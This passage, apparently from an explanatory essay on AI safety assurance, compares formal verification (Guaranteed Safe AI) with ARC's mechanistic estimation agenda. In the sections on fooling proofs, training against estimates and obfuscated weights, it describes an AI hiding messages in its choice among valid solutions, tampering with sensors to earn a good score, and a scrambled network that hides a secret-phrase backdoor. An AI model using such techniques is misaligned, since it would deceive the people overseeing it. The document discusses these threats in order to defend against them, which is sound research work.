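Worst-case bounds on large networks tend to become vacuous because small errors compound. Hatfield-Dodds says that formally verifying a model's weights is completely intractable, even for a model with only a few billion parameters.

Guaranteed Safe AI can avoid this obstacle by verifying what the model produces. In his interview with AXRP, Gross also prefers this approach for guarantees about behaviour. He would have a language model write ordinary code for a critical system rather than run inside it, because the code is smaller and easier to prove things about. If a network has to do the task itself, he would simplify it, figure out how it works, and have an AI write a new version on the same principles.

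Verifying ordinary code is laborious too. Gross says a proof has traditionally taken 10 to 100 times as many lines as the program it verifies. For Linux, which has about 30 million lines, that would mean 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. He thinks AI could make proofs on this scale practical. In 2025 he already considered the best models capable of most of the reasoning involved, and he thought the remaining work was mainly engineering.

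Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted that ordinary code could take over every critical job. He suggested that airports still employ air traffic controllers because people do the work better than any program that could be verified. Hatfield-Dodds likewise expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If they are right, verified code will replace some networks, but the hardest tasks will still need some other safety argument.

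A guarantee doesn't always have to rule out failure completely. Dickson takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, and the reply calls this a false dichotomy. A proof might show that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, or, more weakly, only that an estimate will become correct if a program runs for long enough. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure.

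Allowing some failures can greatly weaken a claim, as an example from Gross shows. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. The proof also rules out attackers running any program they like through the browser, because such a program could print a document. A claim that unrequested printing is rare would not rule this out, since an attacker could deliberately cause the rare case.

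### Can the system fool the proof?

If a proof covers every input, a deceptive system has no untested situation in which to misbehave. The system also can't persuade a proof checker to accept an invalid proof. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people can trust it without understanding the proof or the AI that found it.

An intelligent system could still exploit whatever the proof leaves out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. An AI could also hide a message in a harmless-looking solution, a technique called *steganography*. If 1,000 power-grid schedules meet the specification, the verifier would approve any of them, and the AI could encode about 10 bits in its choice.

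The proposed remedy is to also require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so each response conveys at most 1 bit, though 1,000 responses could still convey 1,000 bits. Many practical problems have more than one acceptable solution. For these, the reply to critics suggests limiting how much information the choice of solution can carry.

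A proof therefore protects against deception within the scope of its specification and world model. Most of the remaining risk comes from errors in those two descriptions, which people have to write and check.

### ARC's alternative

The Alignment Research Center's plan has four steps:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into *advice* for a mechanistic estimator.
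3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make this estimate acceptably small.

ARC hopes to discourage a catastrophic behaviour before it has occurred even once in testing. One of its researchers wrote ARC's account of the plan from his own point of view. He warns that much of what is now central doesn't appear in earlier accounts, including David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025).

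The advice has to solve a problem that section 6 left open. Cumulant propagation gives good estimates for networks with random weights, but training makes weights far from random. ARC's current idea is to describe a trained network as a typical member of some more specialised family. For example, suppose every second weight in a layer repeats the one before it. Such a layer would be extremely unusual if all the weights were independent, but it is typical of layers made by drawing half the weights at random and copying each one. An estimator given the copying rule could then treat the rest as random.

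For a real network, the description could include the process that produced it. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go without any training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to recreate it. But running that short description would mean repeating the whole training process, so ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

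The plan is less precise about which behaviour to reward. It needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, and ARC has done little recent work on this. Harm is therefore difficult to specify for estimates as well as for proofs.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* might eventually help. If researchers understood why a model normally does well, they might notice when it got a good score for a different reason, such as tampering with the cameras to make the world look safe. According to ARC, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and most of the work on it is on hold.

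### When nobody has found the structure

An estimate can be badly wrong when it leaves out structure that nobody has noticed. ARC is betting that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, but an explanation helps only if someone finds it before using the model.

ARC's second bet is therefore that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. ARC's executive director, who returned to lead it in 2026, thinks this bet is more likely to fail than succeed. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

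The evidence is thin because ARC still lacks a non-trivial example that it fully understands. ARC says good toy examples would be a major success and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Training against an estimate

Training a model to lower its estimated risk of catastrophe can make the estimate wrong. Suppose 1,000 candidate models each cause a catastrophe on 1 input in 10,000, but estimates of that rate vary from ten times too low to ten times too high. A developer who picks the model with the lowest estimate will probably see a figure close to 1 in 100,000, even though that model is no safer than the others.

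Gradient-based training could be worse than choosing from a list. It adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the estimate, which might create relationships that the estimator doesn't account for.

Certified training, described in the previous section, doesn't have this weakness. It also trains a network against a calculated number, but that number can be a sound bound. However much training lowers the bound, the true worst-case loss on those inputs never exceeds it. Training can still exploit a bad specification, but not an error in the bound. Gross values proofs partly because they give a powerful optimiser a target that is hard to cheat.

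ARC proposes adding every fact the model learns to the estimator's advice, so that the estimator has as much information as the model. If the model's harmful plan relied on a chemical reaction that people don't know about, the advice would include that reaction and the estimator could predict the harm. This would remove an important source of exploitable errors. But the monitoring would have to catch every relevant fact, and ARC hasn't shown how to do that even for a small trained network.

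### Obfuscated weights

Cryptography suggests that some structure may be impossible to find in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. ARC describes it as a way to scramble any program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond how it behaves. The formal guarantee is only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell their scrambled versions apart. A scrambled network might behave normally except when it receives one secret phrase. An auditor who had only the weights could run it many times and analyse it for years without finding the phrase.

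ARC accepts that ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless against weights that someone deliberately scrambled in this way. It argues that the analysis should instead happen during training, as each new piece of structure enters the weights. An observer who followed every step might know about the secret phrase even if nobody could recover it afterwards.

This reply is reasonable for a developer who controls the training, but it does not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished model. It also assumes that the structure is recognisable when it first appears. ARC believes monitoring is necessary for a robust estimator but has not shown that monitoring is enough.

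Obfuscation would also make it harder to prove things about weights, since finding a short proof also depends on finding structure. It is less of a problem for Guaranteed Safe AI when the approach is used to verify individual outputs, because how the model arrived at them doesn't matter.

### Combining proofs, estimates and tests

A developer can use different methods for different parts of a system. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection and expect the level of rigour to vary between parts. In a self-driving car, engineers might model the sensors much more precisely than the behaviour of pedestrians. The car would also have a *runtime monitor*, which checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety requirements takes over, because switching off the main controller alone would be dangerous in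 a moving car.

Engineers could sensibly prove properties of the backup system, estimate how often the main controller makes mistakes, and test whatever neither method can handle, but the results are difficult to combine. Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 1,000, the monitor fails on 1 trip in 1,000, and engineers have proved that the backup always stops the car safely when the monitor triggers it. If the failures are unrelated, both happen on about 1 trip in a million. But if fog causes both the controller and the monitor to fail, both failures could happen on as many as 1 trip in 1,000, even though the proof about the backup would still be correct.

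Combining the parts therefore relies again on the presumption of independence. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply the failure rates of redundant components in the same way, but only if those rates are independent. A safety case that includes a proof still has to justify that the rates are independent.

A proof also guarantees less when it relies on an assumption that is only usually true. Suppose a proof shows that a motor is safe as long as the main controller never requests a speed above 100. If the controller exceeds that limit once in 10,000 requests, the proof doesn't cover that request, and the claim that the whole system is safe becomes an estimate. Engineers could restore the guarantee with a simple program that rejects any request above 100, but the program would sometimes reject requests that would have been harmless.

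If a specification uses a neural network to recognise a concept such as harm, a proof can show only that the system never does anything the network labels harmful. The system could still cause kinds of harm that the network fails to recognise.

### What developers can claim today

Research funding has moved towards areas where specifications are easier to write. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. Its current director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA (2025) then cancelled the selection process for one strand of the programme. It widened another from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, which includes verifying software and hardware.

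In its *Safeguarded AI* announcement, ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI and plans to demonstrate the toolkit in cybersecurity. This doesn't show that the original aim was impossible. But the objections about world models are weakest for software, because a program's rules are already written down. For example, engineers have fully verified seL4, a small operating-system core.

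*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that quantitative and formal methods can't yet support strong assurances about how frontier models behave. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that developers relied on independent testing and on *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. ARC's estimates can't yet support strong assurances either, because they don't work on trained networks of any useful size.

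A *safety case* is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For a frontier model, that argument can't yet rest on a proof or a mechanistic estimate of how the model will behave. It could include proofs about smaller parts of the system, such as the software that controls who can access the model.
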